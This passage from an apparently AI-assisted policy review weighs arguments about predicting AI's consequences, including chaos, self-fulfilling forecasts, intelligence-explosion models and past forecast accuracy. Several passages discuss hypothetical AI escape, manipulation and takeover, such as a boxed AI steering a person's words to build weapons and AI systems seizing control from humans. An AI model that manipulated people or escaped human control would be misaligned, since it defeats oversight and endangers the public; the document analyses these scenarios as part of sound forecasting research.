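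Several contributors thought the word "unknowable" had done harm. The futurist Anders Sandberg complained that it ends discussion the way an appeal to the will of God does, and Hanson asked Vinge to disown it. Hanson had some reason to expect Vinge to agree. Vinge was the most famous defender of the event horizon thesis, but he seems to have held it only in part, because he made many predictions himself. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, and he predicted that rules built into a superhuman mind would either fail or make it less able than its unrestricted rivals. He also thought we could form our best guesses about the later world by studying how a truly superhuman mind might differ from ours.

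### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper had an argument that does not require any superhuman agent. He gave it in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the belief that history follows laws from which we can read off its course. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how our scientific knowledge will grow.
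3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The middle step rests partly on logic. If a physicist could state today exactly what she will discover next year, she would already have discovered it. Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) illustrates this with a Stone Age man who predicts that someone will invent the wheel. His companions ask what a wheel is, and in explaining the rim, the spokes and the axle, he invents it. Popper thought the limit applied equally to calculating machines. If he was right, a superintelligence could not predict its own later discoveries either.

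AI makes the argument more important than it was in 1957. Researchers already use AI to find algorithms and write mathematical proofs, whereas a new kind of loom changes how much cloth people have and affects what they know only indirectly. The more discoveries AI produces, the more of its total effect depends on what those discoveries are.

The reply is that we can often forecast that a problem will be solved without knowing the solution. President Kennedy proposed in May 1961 to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, but NASA did not decide how to do it until July 1962, when it chose to use a small separate craft for the landing. Engineers already had good grounds for thinking that some method would work, because they knew the distances, the weights and roughly what rockets could lift, and they had more than one plausible approach. Researchers who extrapolate the loss of a large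 language model similarly forecast the size of an improvement without knowing what the model will have to learn to achieve it.

This reply covers only problems that somebody has already posed. It would not have helped a forecaster in 1960 to connect the laser with telephone calls. Even when a problem has been posed, the consequences sometimes depend on the form of the solution. For example, knowing that someone will build AGI by 2040 would not be enough to predict who will control it. If it runs on an ordinary phone, governments will find it very hard to control who uses it. If it needs a data centre the size of a small town, a few companies and states will control it.

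Nielsen's contribution to Hanson's collection includes an example that supports both sides. In 1982 two groups of physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. This result constrains every future technology, including any that a superintelligence might design. But the proof used only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, and they went more than half a century without seeing what those facts implied. Even with a complete theory of physics, people would still have discoveries to make about its implications.

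Popper accepted that some social prediction was possible, such as economists predicting what would happen under certain conditions. He limited his argument to developments that new knowledge could influence. The argument is strongest against people who treat a long trend as a law. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal production doubled. Fisher and Severini describe how he extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns covers the whole history of the universe, and they report that the systems theorist Graeme Snooks accuses him of unscientific historicism.

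A trend, unlike a law, continues only while its causes do. World population grew faster and faster for centuries, until people who expected their children to survive began to have fewer of them. Alexander Chislenko, who also wrote for Hanson's collection, recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. Chislenko suspected that people tend to get excited about a trend just before it peaks. Each generation had picked a different one, from population to energy to space travel to computing power. These examples are a reason to ask what drives a trend in AI before extending it, though some trends do continue for decades.

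### Small errors that grow

In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points lead to very different results. Even if the system follows exact laws with no element of chance, predictions eventually fail because nobody can measure the starting point perfectly and the error grows exponentially.

Heninger (2023) uses a simplified game of pinball to show that some outcomes cannot be predicted in principle. The ball moves at a constant speed on a flat, frictionless board and changes direction only when it bounces off one of several round disks. Because the disks are curved, a tiny error in the ball's position becomes a larger error in its direction after each bounce. AI Impacts, the research group that published the analysis, estimates that the error grows about fivefold with each bounce. An error the size of an atom therefore grows by a factor of about 244 million (5¹²) in 12 bounces,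 to the size of a disk. After that, nobody can predict which disk the ball will hit, or whether it will hit one. Real pinball machines are even harder to predict.

The general formula for the forecast horizon is T = (1/λ) ln(tolerated error / initial error), where T is how far ahead a forecast remains useful and λ is the rate at which errors grow. Because of the logarithm, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately adds only ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon. In the pinball game, if we count time in bounces, λ is ln 5, or about 1.61, so a thousandfold improvement would add a little over four bounces, and a millionfold improvement would add fewer than nine. Greater intelligence does not help, because the missing information is about the starting point.

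Chaos could limit predictions about AI through its effect on human decisions. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit for weather forecasts at about 10 days, and reports that parts of the human brain are chaotic too. In those parts, the characteristic time, 1/λ, is typically less than a second. By the formula, a scan a thousand times more precise would then extend the forecast by less than seven seconds. Suppose a parliament passes a law on AI by one vote. If the deciding member's choice depended on chaotic activity in her brain, nobody could have predicted the law or its consequences a year earlier.

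The same limit applies to a superintelligence, which makes its effects a little easier to predict. AI Impacts discusses a familiar story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends with the AI building weapons. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because too many of its links would be chaotic. A machine also could not find the perfect way to manipulate someone by running an exact copy of her brain, since the copy and the original would soon behave differently. Chaos therefore lets us rule out some of the things a superintelligence might do, although Vinge's argument suggests that we cannot guess what it might do.

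Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters most for short-term tasks, where detailed prediction is possible, and less for long-term ones such as running a company. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that people helped by narrower AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts finds this unlikely because chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence without removing it, people are bad at many things that are not chaotic, and chief executives may need other qualities, such as charm.

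The standard reply to the argument from chaos is that averages can be predictable even when particular events are not. Nobody can say today whether it will rain in London on 14 July 2035, but July will almost certainly be warmer there than January. For dates too far ahead to forecast in detail, a table of past averages is more accurate than a detailed simulation of the atmosphere. Similarly, a forecaster might be unable to say which companies will lead in AI or which law will pass, but still be able to say something about average wages or the price of routine office work.

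However, AI Impacts points out that past averages help only if the statistics do not drift and the system does not have several stable patterns it could settle into. If a ball is balanced on a ridge between two valleys, the average of its two possible resting places describes neither. Similarly, the control of AI may settle into a pattern where a few companies own all the strongest systems or one where everybody has them, and an early accident might decide which.

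An AI breakthrough would also change the statistics themselves, so past averages are a poor guide to its consequences. Climate scientists face a similar difficulty, because carbon dioxide is changing the averages they study. They can still predict warming, because the physics of heat still applies in the new climate. Economists also have some principles that should still hold after a breakthrough. If a machine can do a job for a tenth of the cost, people who do the same job will find it hard to keep their old wages. But these principles are less precise than the equations for heat. Economists can use them to predict that wages in one occupation will tend to fall, but not how much the whole economy will change.

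It is also uncertain how far societies are chaotic in the strict sense. Physicists can prove chaos in simple systems such as the pinball game, while AI Impacts calls it likely but hard to prove for markets and other systems with many interacting parts. Some institutions counteract chaos. A central bank, like the thermostat, responds to surprises to keep inflation near a target, so an economist may forecast inflation in five years' time with more confidence than next month's oil price. Whether AI makes the consequences less predictable therefore depends partly on whether such institutions keep working.

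### Forecasts that change what they predict

One argument is that a published prediction about society, unlike a weather forecast, can alter the event it predicts, because some people act on it. A complete forecast would have to account for this reaction, which itself depends on the forecast. The argument concludes that a public prediction of human affairs can make itself false or true, however good the evidence behind it.

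Moore's law is the best-documented case in computing of a prediction that helped make itself true. It began as an observation about how many components fit on a chip. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore's later remark that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it did not keep up with the predicted pace. From the 1990s the American semiconductor industry used the law as the baseline of its shared plans, so suppliers and investors knew what to have ready and when. The prediction was accurate partly because the industry used it as a timetable. Kennedy's deadline had a similar effect on the Moon landing.

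Sarma and colleagues expect forecasts about AGI to work in both directions. Optimistic ones attract money and talent, which speeds up development, but they can also alarm regulators. Pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make governments complacent. The forecasters and the laboratories share friends and incentives, so they may all be wrong in the same way at once. (RAND discloses that language models did most of the drafting of this review, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it.)

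Predicting a race to build AI can help start one. Vinge argued that even if every government feared superhuman machines, laws against them would only ensure that someone else built them first. A government that believes this has a strong reason to build them quickly. Fisher and Severini think the belief that transformative AI is inevitable also creates pressure to be the first to have it. A warning can instead help prevent what it predicts. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a statement by leading researchers that AI might cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, cited the warning when he proposed steps towards governing AI internationally. It is unknown whether such proposals will prevent any harm, but if they do, critics may well say that the warning was false.

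A public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. Suppose that a serious AI accident would have a 40% chance if nobody issued a warning, and that each 10 percentage points of announced risk prompt companies to take precautions that lower the true risk by 5 points. A forecaster who announces 40% will be wrong, because the true risk will fall to 20%. If she announces about 27%, the precautions will lower the risk by about 13 points, to about 27%, and she will be right. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and their colleague Herbert Simon in a separate paper, proved that such a self-consistent forecast exists under fairly general conditions, provided that the reaction changes smoothly with the forecast.

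Political reactions often have thresholds. Suppose a government will ban a technology if the announced risk reaches 30%, and the ban would cut the true risk from 40% to 5%. Announcing a risk of 30% or more would then make the true risk 5%, and announcing a lower one would leave it at 40%, so no published forecast can be correct. In other cases, opposite forecasts could each come true. Suppose each of two states will race to develop a technology if it expects the other to, and won't otherwise. Either forecast, that they will race or that they won't, would come true if everyone believed it, and the evidence about the technology does not favour either.

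A forecaster can respond by making her forecast conditional on what people do. In the example of the ban, she can say that the risk is 40% without a ban and 5% with one. Both statements stay true whatever the government decides, and the government learns more from them than it would from a single number. For the race, she can describe what would happen if both states raced and what would happen if neither did.

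Conditional forecasts can be tested only for the condition that occurs. They can also be mistaken for claims about cause and effect. Governments are more likely to ban a technology when they have seen signs of danger, so accidents might be more common in countries with bans even if every ban reduced the risk. Forecasting what a ban would change therefore requires an understanding of causes. Predicting what will actually happen also requires guessing which condition will hold.

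### How far each argument goes

All four arguments support the weak claim, that the details and timing of the consequences cannot be predicted. Chaos and Popper's argument give it the strongest support, because they would limit even a forecaster as intelligent as the AI systems she was studying. Neither establishes the strong claim, that the direction and size of the consequences cannot be predicted. Chaos could make the direction unpredictable only where the world could settle into several very different patterns, and Popper explicitly allowed for predictions about what happens under stated conditions.

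A forecast can reverse the direction of the outcome it predicts, as when a warning of disaster leads people to prevent it. The argument can therefore support half of the strong claim for unconditional public forecasts about politically sensitive events, such as a race or a ban. It does not rule out conditional forecasts, which can include both direction and size.

The argument from smarter agents comes closest to establishing the strong claim, but it requires a superintelligence whose goals are unknown and whose actions people can't limit. Nobody could then say with much confidence whether its effects would be good or bad for us, though there would still be reason to expect them to be large. Without those conditions, the argument mostly shows that we can't predict the system's individual actions, and we could still predict some of the results. It barely applies to AI systems that are roughly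 as capable as people, or to a superintelligence that does narrow jobs under effective control. People also have to predict whether an uncontrolled superintelligence will exist, and none of the four arguments shows that they can't.

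## How fast AI could change the world, and why estimates diverge

Some consequences of AI may be predictable in principle but come too fast for anyone to predict in practice. Forecasters usually learn about a technology by watching its first effects and correcting their expectations. The engineers who predicted electric cranes in 1895 had seen early installations, and factories then took decades to adapt to them. If AI systems start doing scientific research, many technologies could arrive in the time one used to take, and forecasters would have little time to observe the effects of each one before the next changed the conditions.

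Technologies also affect one another. Suppose it takes ten years to see most of a major technology's effects, and a new one arrives every five years. At any time, the effects of about two are still emerging, so a forecaster has to consider the joint effects of one pair. If new technologies arrive ten times as often and society adjusts no faster, about 20 will overlap, which makes 190 pairs (20 × 19/2). Most pairs won't matter, but it is hard to know in advance which ones will, as it was with the laser and glass fibre.

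The order in which technologies arrive also matters. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine, then inject it into each recipient. To predict the consequences, a forecaster who knew that both were coming would still need to know which would come first, and by how many months.

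### A century of progress in ten years

The philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably produce a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten. They base this figure on an estimate of how fast the world's total research effort will grow.

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. AI's contribution could grow much faster. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and less than three years later a better model cost about four cents. Companies' computing power for running models also grows about 2.5 times each year. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many copies of a model each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this a low estimate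 of the growth in research effort, since companies could use some of the gains to make the models smarter.

Growth this fast has little effect while AI does hardly any research, but the effect soon becomes large. If AI's research effort equalled 1% of the human total this year, it would reach 25% next year and more than six times the human total the year after. Someone who measured AI's share only every few years might miss the change entirely.

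MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect the trends to continue at this rate. They think the largest training runs can grow about 10,000-fold before power supplies and other limits stop the growth. Combined with a 1,000-fold gain from better algorithms and 10,000 times as much computing power for running the models, this would increase AI research effort a hundred-billion-fold over a decade, or a little over tenfold a year. If AI also speeds up the improvement of its own software, which they consider about as likely as not, the average would rise to roughly 40-fold a year.

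More research effort doesn't bring proportionally more progress, because problems get harder as researchers solve the easy ones. A rough calculation shows why the argument can still hold. Effort that grows by 5% a year grows about 130-fold in a century. Fitting the same growth into ten years would require an increase of 63% a year, and effort grows far faster than that even in the slower scenario. The estimates of computing power could therefore be badly wrong without changing the conclusion.

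The conclusion depends much more on the assumption that a shortage of thinking holds technology back. More researchers can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, and expect progress to speed up most in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less in drug development and particle physics. But if the fields that speed up less are also the ones that change daily life most, what MacAskill and Moorhouse count as a century of progress could feel like much less to people outside the laboratories.

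They also imagine the last century's events happening ten times faster. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum over the missiles in Cuba. If everything sped up equally, only the dates would change. But people would think no faster, so it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020 the FDA held its key meeting on the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the vaccine's maker announced the trial results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice.

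MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting problems "grand challenges", meaning developments that force people to make important and hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. AI systems might take control from humans, or a small group might use AI to take control from everyone else. New weapons might include engineered diseases and swarms of drones. Governments would have to decide whether digital minds have rights, who owns resources in space, and how to stop one generation from permanently fixing its values in law and machinery. AI could make public debate much better informed or much more confused. Their list ends with "unknown unknowns", the challenges that nobody has thought of yet.

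The list contains questions people may have to answer, but not the answers they will give. It therefore fits the weak claim, that the details and timing are unpredictable. It fits the strong claim less well, because anyone who thinks progress will be too fast to follow has already forecast its size.

### Why two years of data say little about twenty

To know whether progress will accelerate, a forecaster has to know how today's AI affects the speed at which people build tomorrow's. The philosopher Toby Ord studies a common way of modelling this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026):

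dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, k sets the initial speed, and p is the strength of the feedback. When A doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^p. If p is 1, capability grows by the same percentage every year, like money at compound interest. If p is below 1, each improvement helps with the next one, but the percentage still falls over time. If p is above 1, the percentage keeps rising.

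The table shows what happens with k = 0.1 when A starts at 1. The three solutions are (1 + 0.05t)², e^(0.1t) and 1/(1 − 0.05t)², where t is the time in years.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | infinite |

After two years, the highest and lowest figures differ by only about 2%, and no measure of AI capability is that precise. Three economists could therefore fit the same two years of data equally well and still disagree about whether the next 18 years would bring a little more than a threefold improvement or an explosion. Even after ten years, the figures differ by less than a factor of two.

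Fast progress isn't good evidence of a high p either, since k might be high instead. Suppose a company doubles k to 0.2 by hiring more people, while p stays at 0.5. After two years A is 1.44, well ahead of the 1.23 in the explosive case, but after 20 years it is only 9. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows with a more general model that progress can be rapid without any self-amplifying loop, and that such a loop can start before anyone sees an acceleration. In that model, improvements shared between companies can also make the whole field self-amplifying when no single company is, so someone with perfect data from one company might still miss it.

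The infinite value in the table means only that the equation no longer describes anything real by then. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects infinite capability. One reason it won't happen is that capability may have a ceiling, in which case the curve that looked explosive is the lower part of an S-curve. Another is that each round of improvement takes time, which Ord calls the generation time, because somebody or something has to design, train and test the next system. He proves that capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, however much each system improves on the last.

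He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The same researchers, now running twice as fast, need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The times add up to four years, so there would be infinitely many doublings by then. But if no generation can take less than three months, there will have been only five doublings after four years, a 32-fold gain, and speed will then grow 16-fold a year. That would still be faster than any institution has had to deal with. How far such growth goes depends on the lowest possible generation time and on any ceiling, and early data contain even less information about those than about p.

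### The feedback loop inside AI companies

The most careful attempt to measure the feedback so far is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026). Its lead author works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The model multiplies three quantities:

1. how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster;
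2. how much a more capable AI adds to research effort;
3. how much better algorithms add to capability.

If the product is greater than 1, progress will speed up even if the company hires nobody and buys no more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues put the first quantity at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at about 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise the company's research productivity by more than about 15%.

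They estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point ((ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.087). Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point.

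The loop is probably too weak for now, but the margin depends heavily on the return on research effort. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for this return in three areas of AI. At 1.9, the threshold falls to about 8%, which the generous figure of 9% exceeds. The loop could also be weaker than these figures suggest. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running AI coders grew 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of effort is achieving less. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect of each extra point has been rising, so an average over 16 points may understate the effect of the most recent ones.

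Chan and colleagues are more worried. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They calculate that if AI did all AI research, the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

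They acknowledge many possible obstacles. Good ideas may become harder to find, data may run short, and a few tasks that AI can't do may hold up all the rest. Computing power could be decisive, because an explosion driven by software alone isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The available data do not show whether they have to. A large training run can also take three months or more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so both could keep getting shorter even without new chips. This is a fair answer to the claim that three months is a fixed minimum, but some minimum probably exists, and if it does, Ord's argument applies.

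Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers moving from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code in 2023 to agents that write whole files. It also warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

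These figures describe a real and very fast change in how people at one company work, but they are less useful for estimating the feedback. The company used its own models to rate how much of the work was AI-led, and nobody outside can repeat the exercise. A share of code also doesn't measure how much harder the same progress would have been without AI. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the spring of 2026 as in 2024, but staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and even that was probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer a randomised trial, in which some researchers get a better model and others don't.

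An acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The total computing power needed falls only by about half, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call such a brief acceleration a growth spurt. While one is happening, a forecaster would have trouble distinguishing it from the start of an explosion.

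The acceleration might also be narrow. The feedback loop requires AI that is good at writing code, running experiments and checking scores, but not AI that is good at running a school or negotiating a merger. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to easily checked tasks, such as software and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than one across the whole economy. In that case, MacAskill and Moorhouse could be right about progress in AI laboratories but wrong about how fast the rest of the world will change.

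### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, through the same gradual process of adoption as electricity and the internet. They call all three technologies "normal", by which they do not mean unimportant.

They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each step has its own speed, and adoption depends on how fast people can change their habits, contracts, training and laws. Factory owners spent decades rebuilding their factories to use electric motors, and a better motor would not have spared them that work. By the same reasoning, a more capable AI model does not by itself lead a hospital to reorganise its wards.

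Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that was supposed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to ask for long trials, even if the next tool came from a much more intelligent system.

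Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the spread of chatbots should be measured by hours of use. Counting users instead makes chatbots seem to have spread faster than almost any earlier technology. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, and it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also give little weight to exam results. A model can pass the bar exam, but legal work involves more than answering exam questions, and the parts that no test captures may be the hardest to automate.

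Learning also takes time. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI system would have to learn it by doing the work, at the speed the work happens. In fields such as medicine and social policy, where learning depends on experiments on people, ethics and law limit how quickly anyone can run them.

If all this is right, predicting the consequences of AI is easier in one respect, because they arrive gradually. People can watch the early effects and correct course without having to foresee the whole change. Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy of resilience on this reasoning.

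Their opponents have three good replies. AI systems might take over some of the work of adoption, such as redesigning procedures and moving a firm's records into a new system, which would speed up adoption. Harm can also come before widespread adoption, since a single group can release a virus with AI's help while hospitals are still deciding how to use the technology. And AI companies have themselves adopted AI very quickly for the work that matters most to the argument from speed, so the essay's case is much stronger for hospitals and law firms than for the companies that build the models.

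However, some people who fear an explosion agree with its general point. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far more capable than people might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Resistance can also slow AI laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

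### What firms have adopted and produced

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of firms, the share using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach 80% in early 2036. If it follows an S-curve through the same two figures, it will reach 80% in mid-2033. Both dates are based on two rounded figures and could easily be off by several years, but either would be slow compared with the changes inside Anthropic. A firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts letters with a chatbot or the whole business runs on AI, so the share probably overstates how deeply firms have changed. It may also understate how many people work with AI, because a shop with three employees counts as much as a bank.

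Effects on output are harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than 0.5% a year.

AI ought to have shown its largest gains in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that it raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but raised releases, the finished versions that reach users, by only 30%.

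A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose writing code takes up a share s of the work of a release, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The time for a release falls to (1 − s) + s/2.8 of what it was. To get 30% more releases, this has to equal 1/1.3, which makes s about 0.36. With that share, even infinitely fast coding could never raise releases by more than about 56%. Deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing to ship it would take up all the remaining time. (Some of the extra code may also have been of little value, which would produce the same gap for a different reason.)

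This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the limit lasts only as long as people do the rest of the work at the old speed. If AI learned to do nine-tenths of the work, still at only 2.8 times the human pace, releases would rise by nearly 140%. A forecast based on today's bottleneck therefore depends on predicting which tasks AI will not learn to do, and experts have often been wrong about that.

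### What would tell the two views apart

The adoption figures are weaker evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view than they seem, because MacAskill and Moorhouse would also expect small effects before AI does much of the world's research. For example, someone who holds the normal view might have given a 95% chance to adoption being below 25% in mid-2026, and someone who expects an explosion might have given it 80%. These probabilities are invented, but if they are about right, the Census figure favours the normal view by a ratio of only 95 to 80, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

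Better evidence would come from measuring things the two views predict differently. One sign of a strong feedback loop inside the companies would be algorithms improving much faster than threefold a year while spending on staff and computing power grew no faster than before. If spending also grew faster, for example because a company put 100 times more computing power into AI coders, that alone might explain the acceleration. Another sign would be a randomised trial in which one extra point on the capabilities index raised research productivity by more than the threshold, whether that turns out to be 15% or 8%. If such results continued year after year, the case for a growth spurt would weaken.

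If releases outside the companies start to catch up with coding, AI has begun to do the work around the code as well. Fields with slow physical steps would be even more informative. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast would look doubtful if AI had done most AI research for several years and new medicines and materials were still arriving at the old rate. Narayanan and Kapoor's would look doubtful if hospitals, courts or power companies handed important decisions to AI within two or three years of AI becoming able to make them, and output rose as a result.

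The two sets of signs could also conflict, if change is explosive in the laboratories and slow everywhere else. Public statistics would eventually show the slow change, but the companies that run the laboratories own nearly all the data on them.

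## What past technology forecasts got right and wrong

Rosenberg's stories can't show how often experts misjudge an invention. Measuring that requires taking a whole list of old forecasts, including the dull ones, and marking each one right or wrong, which few people have tried.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) assessed the list's accuracy. As Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts rated the forecasts from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been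 thinking, with 3 for an innovation that might still arrive. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 passed.

The panel gave some of its best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, pervasive use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. It gave its worst ratings to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with no more than about half in each of the other eight fields, which included health, transport and defence.

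Albright thinks steady trends explain the difference. By 1967, computers and communication equipment had been getting more capable and cheaper for years. Greater capability allowed more complex uses, and lower costs let more people experiment, which led to further improvements. A forecaster who expected this to continue could work out what people would soon be able to afford.

The falling cost seems to be the more important half of this explanation. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler pointed to a trend in travel speed that looked just as strong. The fastest travellers went at about 100 miles an hour in the 1880s, 400 in 1938, 800 by 1958, and 18,000 in orbit soon afterwards. Yet airliners today fly no faster than those of 1970. Flying faster than sound burned far more fuel, whereas computers became cheaper as they became faster. Albright proposed his explanation after seeing the scores,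 and only one field in nine did well, so it should be tested on other lists of forecasts.

Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. They wrote that they would agree with about 90% to 95% of the estimates in their list of a hundred innovations. Muehlhauser considers a kinder reading, in which they meant only that most of the innovations had a good chance, perhaps 65% to 90%. He doubts it because they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds, give or take a factor of five, which means a chance between about 17% and 83%. Each of the first hundred should therefore have had a chance above 83%. Kahn and Wiener did much worse than untrained people, who tend to be right 70% to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard quiz questions.

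It is harder to say whether 45% is a good score. Nobody in 1967 asked other engineers how likely the same hundred innovations were, so we can't tell how many of the correct forecasts were obvious at the time.

### Forecasts about population, energy and the economy

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Muehlhauser worked, later funded a larger study. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The foundation chose 17 documents for their analytical rigour and relevance to its work, including *The Limits to Growth*, United Nations projections of urban population, and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Mullins dropped one document because it only repeated other people's forecasts. The other 16 contained 761 forecasts clear enough to assess, and researchers could check 435 of them.

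A forecast succeeded if it missed the event's date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to fall within it. A 1972 forecast, for example, predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 that year and reached 380 around 2005. The forecast succeeded because it was off by about five years, and a 28-year forecast could be off by just over eight.

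By this standard, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. Extending numerical trends worked best, at 48%, followed by looser descriptions of trends (41%), computer models (38%), scenarios (30%) and asking experts (16%). Forecasts about population succeeded 41% of the time and those about technology 37%. Forecasts about the economy did worst, at 19% (17 of 91).

The ranking of methods is less informative than it looks, because almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report and all the looser trend forecasts came from one NASA document. Asking experts may be a poor method, or RAND's experts may have chosen harder questions. The weak result for economics has a similar problem, because over half of the economics forecasts came from scenarios, which also did poorly elsewhere.

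The test does not support Mullins's conclusion that every method beats a random guess. Mullins assumed that a guess would succeed 21% of the time, and checked whether any method did so badly that it was probably worse than guessing. With outliers removed, 10 of the experts' 58 forecasts succeeded, or 17%. Fifty-eight forecasts are too few to show that the experts were worse than guessing, but they don't show that the experts were better either. The 21% also assumes that every predicted event will happen at some point in a 59-year period, but hibernation, one of those events, has not happened. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, says he does not find this baseline convincing.

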